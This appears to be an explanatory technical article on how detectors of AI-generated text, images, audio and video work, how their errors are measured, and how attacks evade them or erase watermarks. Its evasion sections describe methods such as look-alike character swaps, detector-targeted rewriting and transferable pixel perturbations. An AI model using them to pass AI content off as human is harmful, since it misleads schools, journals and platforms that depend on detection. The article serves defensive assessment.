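# Attacks on deployed detectors of AI-generated content: continuous assessment and mitigation

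## How AI-content detectors work and how their errors are measured

An AI-content detector is a system that estimates or verifies whether artificial intelligence (AI) generated or altered a text, an image, an audio recording or a video. Publishers, schools and online platforms use detectors to decide what to label, what to investigate and sometimes what to reject. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to one of its tracks through a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Because detectors can have such consequences, some people alter AI-generated content until a detector misses it, and others may try to make a detector flag content that no AI produced. Developers test detectors before release,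 but many of the attacks come afterwards and keep changing. Measuring the damage from an attack, or checking whether a repair has worked, requires knowing what evidence the detector uses and how to count its errors.

There are three types of detector. Forensic detectors infer origin from features of the content itself. Watermark detectors search for an imperceptible pattern that the generator placed in the content. Metadata checks verify a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file. Only forensic detection works without the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, so it is the usual choice for content of unknown origin.

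### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector works from the content alone. Many are classifiers, which developers build by training a neural network to separate human-made examples from AI-made ones. For text, the human examples usually date from before 2022, when large language models (programs that write one word or word fragment, called a "token", at a time) came into wide use. Developers get the AI examples by having a language model rewrite the human texts, so that both sets cover the same subjects. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) describe this as standard practice in *Hitting a Moving Target*. Nakajima and Mizuno built small detectors this way from 3,164 scientific abstracts and their AI rewrites. When the test rewrites came from the same model version as the training rewrites, the detectors caught a median of 99.9% of them while flagging about 1% of human abstracts.

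Other forensic detectors are statistical tests, which use the word probabilities of an existing "reference" language model. For each token *x*<sub>i</sub> in a text, the reference model supplies a probability given the tokens before it. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

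Language models favour tokens that they rate as probable, so their text tends to have a higher average token probability than human text. *AEyeDE* (2026) describes variants of this measure that use a token's rank among the candidates, or the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability falls. The fall tends to be larger for AI text, because more of its words were already the model's best choice at that point. Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models.

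A detector outputs a number or a label. Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used, labels text as fully AI-generated, AI-assisted, or fully human-written. Studies score the AI-assisted label differently, which makes their results harder to compare than they look. Nakajima and Mizuno count an AI rewrite as missed only if Pangram labels it fully human-written, whereas Ren and colleagues give the AI-assisted label half credit, so Pangram could get two different scores on the same texts.

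A negative result from a forensic detector means that the content did not look enough like the AI content the method can detect. How strongly this suggests human authorship depends on the generator. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) found that Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but did worse than chance on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older open model. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote something, and weakest for generators that nobody has tested.

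### Watermark detectors

A watermark detector needs the content and a secret key. In one common design for text, the generator uses the key to choose between words that would serve equally well. The detector then checks how closely the words match the choices the key would have produced, and returns a likelihood that the generator was involved. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a system of this type for Claude models.

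A negative result from a watermark detector does not indicate that a person wrote the text, since another company's model may have written it under a different key or with no watermark. The detector can also miss text from the model it is meant to detect. Short passages contain too few word choices for a reliable signal, factual statements leave little freedom in wording, and heavy editing replaces the words that carried the pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that a positive result cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

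### Checks of signed metadata

The main open standard for signed metadata comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Under this standard, the camera or software that makes a file attaches a record with statements about when and where the content originated, which tools changed it and whether AI was used. The record also holds a hash, a short code computed from the content. If the content changes, it no longer matches the hash. The tool signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

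A check reads the file and returns the recorded statements with a verdict on the record. The docs.rs documentation for a programming library that implements the C2PA standard lists three verdicts. "Invalid" means the record is malformed, "valid" means the cryptographic checks succeed, and "trusted" means the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on a list of trusted ones. None of these verdicts evaluates the pixels or the words. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from a standards body for the news media, explains that such software performs no AI check on the content. It extracts the information the creator or publisher put there and tests whether anyone has tampered with it since. A record rated "trusted" can still contain a false statement.

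Most files that people check will have no provenance record. People can infer very little from this, because signing is optional and many ordinary tools strip metadata. OpenAI's public verification tool looks for both signed metadata and a watermark, and according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it draws no definitive conclusion when it finds neither. IPTC hopes that missing metadata will one day count as a warning, but C2PA does not want files without a record to be universally less trusted. C2PA's caution seems right for now, because a genuine file can lose its record by passing through a publisher's own content management system.

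### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Forensic and watermark detectors usually produce a score, a number that rises as the evidence for AI generation grows. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags everything that scores above it. Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags:

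TPR = flagged AI items / all AI items

FPR = flagged human items / all human items

A check for signed metadata has no score threshold to adjust, but it still has a true positive rate (TPR). If nine in ten AI-generated images lose their signed metadata before they reach a platform, the check catches at most 10% of them, however strong the cryptography is.

Measuring either rate requires known samples, meaning items whose origin the tester knows. Labels from another detector can't replace them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compares five detectors on 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, using Pangram's verdicts as the reference. This measures agreement with Pangram, so a detector that correctly labels an article Pangram got wrong is scored as making an error. The number of samples also matters. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 abstracts from before the release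 of ChatGPT through Pangram, which flagged one. That is an FPR of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 0.11%. With 100 human samples, a single false flag would have given an FPR of 1%.

Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so a TPR means little without the matching FPR. A detector that flags everything, for example, has a TPR of 100%. Researchers therefore often report TPR at 1% FPR, which is the share of AI content caught when the threshold allows one false flag per hundred human items. To set such a threshold, Shill and Nandi split their human documents in half, set the threshold at the score that 99% of the first half fell below, and measured errors on the second half. Across nine detectors, these thresholds flagged 1.1% of the unseen human documents in one collection of text and 0.9% in the other.

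The match was close because both halves came from the same collection. On other text, the actual FPR can be quite different from the nominal 1%. For the detector in *MELD* (2026), a threshold meant to give a 1% FPR produced 1.6% across all validation texts and 5.5% on those of at most 192 words.

Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen human item. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) warns that AUROC averages performance over the whole range of FPRs, most of which are too high for any school or journal to tolerate.

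A detector can have an AUROC of up to 0.99 and still catch no AI text at 1% FPR, because the part of the ROC curve between 0 and 1% FPR adds at most 0.01 to the area. For example, suppose that 5% of human authors write in a formulaic style that scores above every AI text, while the other 95% score below every AI text. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of the human authors lies above every AI text, so the TPR is zero.

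Real detectors show the same problem in milder form. In Shill and Nandi's tests on unaltered text, RADAR, a trained classifier, had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.874 versus 0.854), but at 1% FPR it caught 24% of the AI texts and Binoculars caught 74%. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the operator has set the threshold well. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports two classifiers for Kazakh text that both had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998 but flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages at their default threshold.

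### How many flags are right

TPR and FPR describe a detector's behaviour on AI items and on human items separately. A person looking at a flag wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this flag is correct. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all items that are AI-generated. With π for the base rate,

share of flags that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and it screens 10,000 documents, of which 10% are AI-generated. It flags 900 of the 1,000 AI documents and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If evasion cuts the TPR to 30% and nothing else changes, the detector flags 300 AI documents and the same 90 human ones, so 77% of its flags are correct.

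| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI documents flagged | 900 | 300 |
| AI documents missed | 100 | 700 |
| Human documents flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 77% |
| AI share of the unflagged documents | 1.1% | 7.3% |

Besides missing 700 documents, the detector now produces less trustworthy flags. It still makes 90 false accusations, but only 300 correct ones instead of 900. A panel used to nine flags in ten being correct would now be wrong almost one time in four if it kept relying on them. The FPR would not reveal the problem, because the detector treats human authors exactly as before.

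The operator does not see the rows in the table, only that total flags fell from 990 to 390. The same drop would occur if the detector's accuracy had not changed and the AI share of the documents had fallen from 10% to about 3.3%. The operator can distinguish a successful attack from a real fall in AI use by testing the detector on samples of known origin, but not by counting flags.

These problems are worse when the base rate of AI-generated text is low. If only 1% of the 10,000 documents are AI-generated, the undamaged detector produces 90 correct flags and 99 false ones. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a similar case with an FPR of 5%, where only about 16% of the flags are right. If half of the essays were AI-generated, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. A vendor's claim that its flags are "95% accurate" therefore can't be interpreted without the base rate.

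### Attack, ordinary processing and drift

Several things can change these error rates after release, and they call for different responses. Evasion means changing AI-generated content so that a detector misses it, which lowers the TPR. Forgery means making content falsely appear to carry a generator's mark or to come from that generator. Forging a watermark onto a genuine photograph creates a false positive, and a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal this risk because they carry no forged marks.

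Ordinary processing can do similar damage without an attack. OpenAI lists uploading, downloading, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break signed metadata. With text, the common case is a writer who asks a language model to polish a draft. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, reproduced this with 1,800 human texts and four language models, using instructions that deliberately included no aim of evading detectors. At 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker form of DetectGPT, caught 91.2% of the texts the models wrote from scratch but only 30.8% of the human texts they rewrote. AUROC fell much less, from 0.990 to 0.874. Whether the 69% of rewritten texts it did not flag are errors depends on what the operator wants to find. The models reworded a person's ideas, so an operator who forbids AI authorship but permits AI editing would not want those texts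 flagged.

Shill and Nandi point out that people routinely run their writing through grammar correction and reformatting, while most robustness tests compare altered AI text with untouched human text. A false positive rate measured on untouched text may therefore understate how often detectors wrongly flag human writing in practice.

Drift is a change in generators, users or content that alters a detector's accuracy without any attack. New generators are the best-documented cause. For each vendor, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on earlier models and tested them on the next release, always at 1% FPR. The detectors still worked on most releases, but in the worst case the TPR fell from above 99% for one model to 3.8% for its successor. The age of the training models was a poor predictor of these failures. A detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by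 the much later Qwen3.8, whereas one trained only on OpenAI's GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of those by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. Image detection has declined more steadily. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) applied existing detectors to images from posts on the social network X and found that the TPR of one of them, RINE, fell from 74.7% in early 2023 to 39.3% in late 2025, while FPRs stayed roughly level.

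Human writing also changes over time, and the resulting detector errors harm human authors. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on individual sentences from later human abstracts. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 14.1% for 2010 to 26.6% for 2020, years before AI writing was common. The rise matters more than the rates themselves, which are high because single sentences carry little evidence.

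*Frontier models need only one text*, however, offers some evidence that detectors can work on new stories. It used two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as detectors, and they did about as well on 200 stories from after their training cutoffs as on older fiction. All the AI prose in those 200 stories came from the same two models, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors would do as well on text from new generators.

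Evasion and a new generator both lower the true positive rate while the false positive rate stays steady, so an operator cannot distinguish them from the error rates alone and has to find out what changed in the content.

### What a test at release describes

A TPR is an average over the AI items the tester collected. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the text from an established model and 3.8% of the text from a new one, as in the sharpest drop Nakajima and Mizuno report. If the new model produces a fifth of the AI text in circulation, the overall TPR is 80%. Once everyone has switched to the new model, the TPR is 3.8%, even though the detector has not changed. The TPR measured at release is still correct for the generators in use at the time.

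A detector's measured error rate also depends on the content available when it was tested. When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as AI-generated or AI-assisted. At about the same time, Pangram reported a detection rate of 99.5% for the same model. Ren and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest the length of the texts or their own prompt and data as possible reasons. Both figures may well be accurate for the texts tested, in which case a journal could infer little from either about its own submissions. Pangram's results on the abstracts improved considerably after an update in May.

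Attacks are the hardest part of a release test to sample in advance, because testers can include only those they know or can invent. The released detector then stays fixed until its next update, and anyone who can query it can keep revising a text and checking the verdict. An attack adjusted to a particular detector in this way is called an adaptive attack, and it cannot be completed before that detector exists. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent search for a way to rewrite abstracts that would evade the detector Pangram. Pangram detected 96% of ordinary AI rewrites and 27% of those produced by the agent's search.

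## How attacks make forensic detectors misclassify content

An attack on a forensic detector succeeds if it brings the score below the threshold and leaves the content usable for the attacker's purpose, even if some signs of AI generation remain. The difficulty depends on how much the content can change and still serve that purpose, what the attacker knows about the detector, and which signal the detector uses.

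### When a change counts as evasion

Write *s*(*x*) for the detector's score on an item *x* and τ for the threshold. The attacker starts with a flagged AI-generated item *x* and looks for an altered version *x*′. Evasion succeeds when

*s*(*x*) > τ, *s*(*x*′) ≤ τ and *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε

Here *d* measures how much the altered version differs from the original in meaning or appearance, and ε is the largest difference at which the two still count as the same content.

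Researchers choose *d* to suit the medium. For video, *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) lets each pixel change by at most ε grey levels on the 0–255 scale. For text, *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) requires a fluent rewrite whose computed similarity to the original stays above a minimum. For speech, *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) requires that a speech recogniser still produce nearly the same transcript and that the speaker's voice remain recognisable. These two conditions ruled out 72% of the 17,405 generated combinations of sound edits. An evasion rate means very little without a stated tolerance, because anyone can get past a detector by replacing the content with something else.

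The tolerance for changes to the content only approximates human judgement, sometimes poorly. A rewrite that drops the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still keep a high similarity score. Cropping a photograph exceeds limits on pixel changes, even though most viewers would not mind.

The definition also shows what makes an item easy or hard to hide. Its margin is the distance between its score and the threshold, *s*(*x*) − τ. The attack's reach is the largest drop in score that any permitted change can produce:

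*r*(*x*, ε) = max [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)] over all *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε

A flagged item stays flagged under every permitted change exactly when its margin (how far its score is above the threshold) is larger than the reach (the most that a permitted change can lower the score). Raising the threshold to protect human authors therefore makes evasion easier, because it reduces every AI-generated item's margin by the same amount. In the video tests by Cakiroglu and colleagues, reach grew almost in proportion to ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change. Results from an attack limited to one grey level could therefore be used to predict the share of clips that would change label at four grey levels, to within 11 percentage points. An attack search tries only some of the permitted changes, so the reach it measures is a lower limit, and a failed attack doesn't show that every permitted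 change would fail.

Studies usually report an attack's success rate only among items that the detector flagged before the attack, which can make a poor detector seem robust. If a detector flags 40% of AI-generated items and an attack makes it miss a quarter of those, the attack's success rate is only 25%, but the detector now misses 70% of all AI-generated items.

### What the attacker can see

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) distinguishes attacks by the attacker's access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients show how to change each pixel to lower the detector's score fastest, and the attacker makes these changes in small steps while staying within the tolerance. The paper considers such access largely unrealistic in practice because operators rarely expose these details. This seems right for commercial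 services, but many research detectors are free to download, and anyone who deploys one unchanged has given attackers white-box access.

A black-box attacker has little or no information about how the detector works internally. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits content and sees the detector's score, while in a decision-based attack the attacker sees only the verdict. Both assume that the attacker can send many queries, so the operator's rules on access matter a great deal. Scores alone can be enough to evade detection. Cakiroglu and colleagues show an example in which a score-based attack caused STREAM, a video detector, to miss a generated clip by changing pixels by no more than one grey level.

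In a transfer attack, the attacker alters content until it fools a substitute detector, then uses it against the real one without any earlier contact with it. This assumes that both detectors rely on similar evidence. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested when this holds by training 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They used two methods to alter 2,000 fake images against each detector, then tested the altered images on all the others.

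On average, the altered images fooled another detector 7.2% of the time with one method and 19.5% with the other. These rates were higher when the substitute detector resembled the target. A shared architecture added 22 percentage points for the first method. For the second, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. When the researchers counted an image as a success if any of its altered copies fooled the target, the average success rate was 64.5%. That figure excludes substitutes that had the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes.

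Whether 7% or 64% better describes the danger depends mostly on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker with one attempt doesn't know which copy will work, but one who can repost a rejected image from another account can try several copies.

Attackers can also alter one copy to fool several substitute detectors at once, which favours changes that work on detectors in general. *RAID* (2025) offers a set of images made this way as a quick test for new detectors, on the reasoning that a detector that fails it is not robust. Passing is less informative, because the images were not made to fool the new detector. For audio, *FoeGlass* (2026) reports that synthetic speech made to fool one detector nearly always fooled others more often than ordinary synthetic speech did. Detectors whose training data included speech from the same generator resisted these attacks better.

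### Signals in text

Computers store text as numbers, one code per character, and a language model's software groups the codes into tokens. Detectors depend on these codes only because the models inside them take tokens as input. Some characters look alike but have different codes, and *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) pointed out that swapping one for another changes the tokens while a reader notices little. According to *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), the swap breaks the affected word into more and smaller tokens and disturbs the detector's numerical representation of the word. A test based on token probabilities then processes a familiar word as a string of unlikely fragments.

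*SilverSpeak* (2024) reports that after letters were swapped for look-alike characters, the verdicts of seven detectors on five datasets had roughly no correlation with the truth. Such swaps are easier to make and undo than most attacks. They leave the wording unchanged, but text searches and spelling checks can stop working on the altered words. Ranganath and Ramesh add that the swaps often make text harder to read and that normalisation, which converts look-alike characters back to standard ones before scoring, can expose them.

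Word-probability statistics are harder to protect. They work because AI text tends to have a higher average log probability *S* than human text, and rewriting lowers *S*. Suppose a text has an *S* of −2.0 per token and the detector flags everything above −2.5. If a rewrite replaces a share *q* of the tokens with words that score −5.0, *S* becomes −2.0 − 3*q*, and the text passes once *q* exceeds one sixth. The rewrite can lose meaning and fluency, since a less likely word is often less suitable. A good rewriter limits this loss by finding words that are unexpected but still fit. Under the StealthRL attack, which Ranganath and Ramesh published in February 2026, four open detectors had a mean TPR of 0.024 at 1% FPR. One of the four was trained on text from GPT-2, a model released in 2019.

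Trained classifiers also pick up style, because any feature that separates the human training examples from the AI ones lowers their error, even if it has little to do with authorship. Ranganath and Ramesh mention a detector for Korean that uses spacing, comma habits and the variety of parts of speech. Such features are useful because they recur across a model's output whatever the subject. But they are only loosely tied to what a text says, so a writer can change them without changing its claims. This does little harm to a factual report but more to a personal essay, where style matters more. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* notes that even spelling mistakes can help a text evade detection, though readers may notice them.

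A paraphrase changes style and word probabilities together, so it is hard to tell which change caused the misclassification. Small edits may be enough to mislead a detector. In *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*, Zhou, He and Sun (2024) made minor changes to machine-written text and found that an attack could compromise a detector in as little as 10 seconds.

### Signals in images, video and sound

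Image generators leave regularities in the pixels, for example in the pattern of fine detail, that are too faint for people to see. Detectors rely on them because they occur in pictures of any subject, whereas visible mistakes such as impossible reflections occur only in some pictures and become rarer as generators improve. But because the regularities are so faint, an attacker can disturb them with changes that people can't see either. Edits to text can't be made that small, because the smallest possible edit is a whole character.

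One family of detectors passes an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Many generators use an autoencoder to produce images, so rebuilding tends to change a generated image less than it changes a photograph. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, imperceptibly modified generated images so that rebuilding changed them more and they passed as real. They tested three detectors on images from three generators. The modified images also fooled detectors other than the one under attack, which makes sense because all three measure how much rebuilding changes an image.

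Some video detectors use motion vectors, which video files store to save space. Each vector records where the best match for a block of pixels lies in the previous frame, so together the vectors summarize movement. An invisible alteration can change many of them, even though they appear hard to attack because gradients do not pass through the compression software. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that the best match is usually only slightly better than the second best, so a small change can alter which one is chosen. The median gap between the two was 0.15 to 0.34 grey levels, and only 5% to 11% of blocks were certain to keep their vector under a change of one grey level.

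Audio detectors use glitches in synthetic speech to identify it, but they also learn incidental features of their training data. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *DeePen*, cite earlier work showing that in some datasets the length of silences was enough to separate fake recordings from real ones. They applied 17 kinds of ordinary sound edits, without any knowledge of the detectors, to test six academic systems and four commercial ones. Two of the commercial systems withstood most of the edits, but every system was vulnerable to at least one. The edits often audibly reduce sound quality, though a listener may blame a bad telephone line.

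Optimised changes impair detectors more than simple processing does, with less loss of quality. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared twelve detectors on five datasets. The six that work on the raw sound wave had an average AUROC of 0.75 on unaltered recordings. Simple processing lowered this to between 0.52 and 0.60, and the strongest gradient-based attack lowered it to 0.09. The other six, which work on spectrograms (images of how frequencies change over time), fell from 0.86 to between 0.43 and 0.50 under simple processing.

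These results are weaker evidence of evasion than they seem, because the tests allowed changes as large as a full-octave pitch shift, which any listener would hear. Uddin and colleagues report that the altered recordings stayed close to the originals, but they measured this mostly at the mildest strength of each change, so the quality figures cannot be matched to the falls in AUROC.

Genuine recordings may be easier to make a detector misclassify than synthetic ones. In the *Proteus* tests, which Resemble AI ran on its own commercial detector, the 100 combinations of edits that moved the score furthest all altered genuine speech and pushed the score towards "fake". The company used only eight recordings, four genuine and four synthetic, so the result is more a reason to run larger tests than a general finding.

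### A study of image detectors

*Fake It Until You Break It* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) covers most of these questions in a single study of images. A security conference published a revised version in July 2026 as *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*. The study uses four detectors. UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP are built on CLIP, a general image model pretrained on pictures and their captions. DRCT-ConvB and Corvi are convolutional networks, which depend more on fine local detail.

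The test set contained 1,500 images, half of them real, drawn equally from three datasets: Synthbuster, Chameleon and a collection of images by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before any attack, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on Synthbuster but only 0.71 on Chameleon. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels.

Four of the five attacks rely on transfer, meaning that changes made to fool one detector can also fool another. The first alters images against a single substitute detector, the second uses all the detectors except the target, and the third adds variation during the search so that the result survives resizing. The fourth computes one pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The fifth queries the target itself a limited number of times. Mavali and colleagues repeated the tests after moderate processing (shrinking and compression, close to what social networks commonly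 do) and after heavy processing, which added blur and noise.

| Average AUROC of the four detectors | No processing | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| One substitute | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Several substitutes | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Several substitutes, varied | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| One pattern for all images | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Queries to the target | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

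An AUROC of zero is worse than guessing. It occurred here because the attacks raised the scores of real photographs as well as lowering those of fakes. A platform where attackers alter only fakes would not see such figures, and accuracy at a fixed threshold better indicates what it would see. Under the varied attack, average accuracy was 1.1%. Since half of the images were fake, the detectors flagged at most 2.2% of the altered fakes. By the same reasoning, they flagged at most about 20% after moderate processing.

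The averages in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The text gives 0.140 for the attack with several substitutes and 0.020 for the varied attack, although the order of the attacks is the same in both. The difference is largest for Corvi, whose AUROC against the attack with several substitutes is 0.503 in the text and 0.000 in the table. It is therefore unclear whether Corvi has any resistance to that attack, but the varied attack defeats it in both the text and the table.

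When the attack used a single substitute detector, the choice of substitute mattered most. Images altered to fool DRCT-CLIP reduced UnivFD's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.180, whereas images altered to fool DRCT-ConvB reduced it only to 0.805. UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP are both built on CLIP, which fits the pattern Mamede and colleagues found for pretraining. Keeping a detector's code secret offers limited protection if an attacker can guess which popular image model it is built on.

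Processing the images weakened nearly all of the attacks, but it also hurt the detectors' performance. Heavy processing alone lowered DRCT-ConvB's AUROC to 0.468, which is below chance, but barely changed UnivFD's. The varied attack kept most of its effect after moderate processing, while the universal pattern lost much of its effect. The varied attack also left the most noticeable changes of the five. Still, image quality limited the attackers less than one might expect, because larger changes mostly made the images worse without making the attacks much more successful.

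To test a commercial detector, Mavali and colleagues submitted 200 images from Synthbuster and Chameleon to HIVE after altering them to fool all four academic detectors. On the unaltered images, HIVE's true positive rate was 99% at a 5% false positive rate. It fell to 62% when pixels changed by up to 4 levels and to 30% when they changed by up to 8. HIVE confirmed the results.

The 30% reflects both missed fakes and false alarms, because altered real photographs scored higher, which raised the threshold needed for a 5% FPR. At HIVE's recommended threshold, the detector still recognised 82% of the Chameleon fakes at 8 levels, compared with 72% at 4 levels, while its accuracy on real photographs dropped from 82% to 69%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong noise on these high-resolution pictures resembles a trace of AI generation. The apparent recovery amounts to about five images, since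 there were only about 50 Chameleon fakes.

Mavali and colleagues tried a defence that replaces the CLIP model inside UnivFD with a version trained to give stable outputs when its input changes slightly. Only the final classification layer then needs training. In the paper's results table, the two variants had an AUROC of 0.605 and 0.722 under the varied attack, against 0.001 for the original detector. The paper's text again differs, giving 0.689 and 0.757. On unaltered images, AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.883 and 0.844. The more resistant variant still had a TPR of only 30% at 5% FPR under attack, compared with 54% without an attack. The researchers reasonably call the defence a preliminary demonstration.

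### A comparable study of video detectors

Cakiroglu and colleagues ran a similar test on video that included this defence. They collected 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, protests and legislatures, and used eight openly available generators to make 10,800 clips of invented politicians. They set each threshold to give a 5% false positive rate and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

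On political video, six published detectors caught at most 36% of the unaltered fakes, and at most 4.5% after changes of one grey level. Because these detectors were already weak on political video, the drop is clearer on a general collection of generated video that resembles their training data. There, STREAM flagged 93% of unaltered fakes and none after changes of two grey levels. One detector based on motion vectors did much better on another collection, where it still flagged 72% of the fakes after changes of two grey levels, but this figure is an upper bound. Uploading did not reliably undo the attacks. Of the altered clips that evaded STREAM, 74% still did so after the standard compression of an upload, although conversion to a lower resolution undid more of the attacks.

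The defence from the image study was partly effective. Its more resistant variant flagged 39% of the political fakes before any alteration, 29% after changes of two grey levels and 24% after changes of four. When the attacker instead altered real footage by four grey levels, the same detector flagged 62% of it as fake.

Cakiroglu and colleagues also built a detector, Tau-Anchor, which combines an image model trained to resist small changes with training that moves the scores of fakes nearest the threshold further above it. It flagged 78% of the unaltered fakes, 67% when they were changed by two grey levels and 59% when they were changed by four, which is still hard to see.

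## How attacks weaken, remove or forge watermarks and signed metadata

Forensic detectors depend on traces that generators leave by accident. A watermark is a trace that the generator's operator designs, so it is possible to calculate how much evidence a passage should contain and how much will survive a given amount of editing. A watermark also points to a particular company, which gives some people a reason to forge it.

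### How a text watermark works

A language model normally picks the next token at random from its candidates. With a watermark, a secret key and a few of the preceding words determine the choice instead. In Anthropic's example, they determine whether "The weather today was cold and" continues with "overcast" or "grey". Anyone with the key can work out which choices it favoured and test whether the text contains too many of them to be a coincidence.

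The arithmetic is easiest for a "green-list" watermark. As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the key splits the vocabulary at each step into a green list and a red list, and the software raises the model's raw scores for green tokens by a fixed amount before the draw. In the simplest version the split also depends on the token just before. The detector rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary, *n* the number of tokens and *g* the number that are green. In unmarked text each token has a chance γ of being green, so the expected count is γ*n*, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)*n*). The test statistic measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above the expected one:

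*z* = (*g* − γ*n*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*n*)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 60% of the tokens in a 400-token passage are green. The expected count is 200, the standard deviation is 10 and the actual count is 240, so *z* = 4. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 30,000 passages. If someone then edits the passage until half of its tokens no longer carry the signal, about 100 of those 200 tokens will be green, along with about 120 of the other 200. The count falls to about 220, and *z* falls to 2. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) is *z* = 2.33, so the detector will miss most passages edited this way.

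| | Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | Share caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 400 | 240 | 4 | about 95% |
| Signal erased from half the tokens | 400 | 220 | 2 | about 36% |
| Same editing, longer text | 1,600 | 880 | 4 | about 95% |

If a share *s* of the tokens keeps its signal, *z* falls to *s* times its original value. Because *z* grows only with the square root of the text's length, the detector needs 1/*s*² times as much text to restore the original value. If half the tokens keep their signal, for example, *z* falls from 4 to 2, and it takes four times as much text to bring it back to 4. If only a quarter do, it takes sixteen times as much.

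Editing also erases more signal than the number of changed words suggests. Each green list depends on the preceding word, so changing one word also disrupts the check on the next. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, a word keeps its signal only if it and its predecessor are both intact, a probability of 0.75², or 56%. If the lists depended on the four preceding words, the figure would be 0.75⁵, or 24%. A variant called Unigram avoids this problem by using one fixed green list. Nemecek and colleagues note that a fixed list is easier to reverse-engineer, so a provider who wants the mark to survive editing may make it easier to copy.

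### SynthID-Text's tournament

A green list changes the model's probabilities, but SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can leave the probabilities of any single response unchanged. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a score for each, called a g-value. The candidates then enter a tournament, where the one with the higher g-value advances from each match. Adding rounds makes the selection favor tokens with high g-values more strongly.

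The simplest possible tournament has one round and two candidates, each with a g-value of 0 or 1. Before anyone computes the g-values, both candidates are equally likely to win, so the winner has the same probabilities as an ordinary draw. If the two candidates are different words, the winner has a g-value of 1 three times out of four. If both draws produced the same word, there is nothing to choose and the g-value is 1 only half the time. With *d* for the chance that the candidates differ,

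average g-value of the winner = 1/2 + *d*/4

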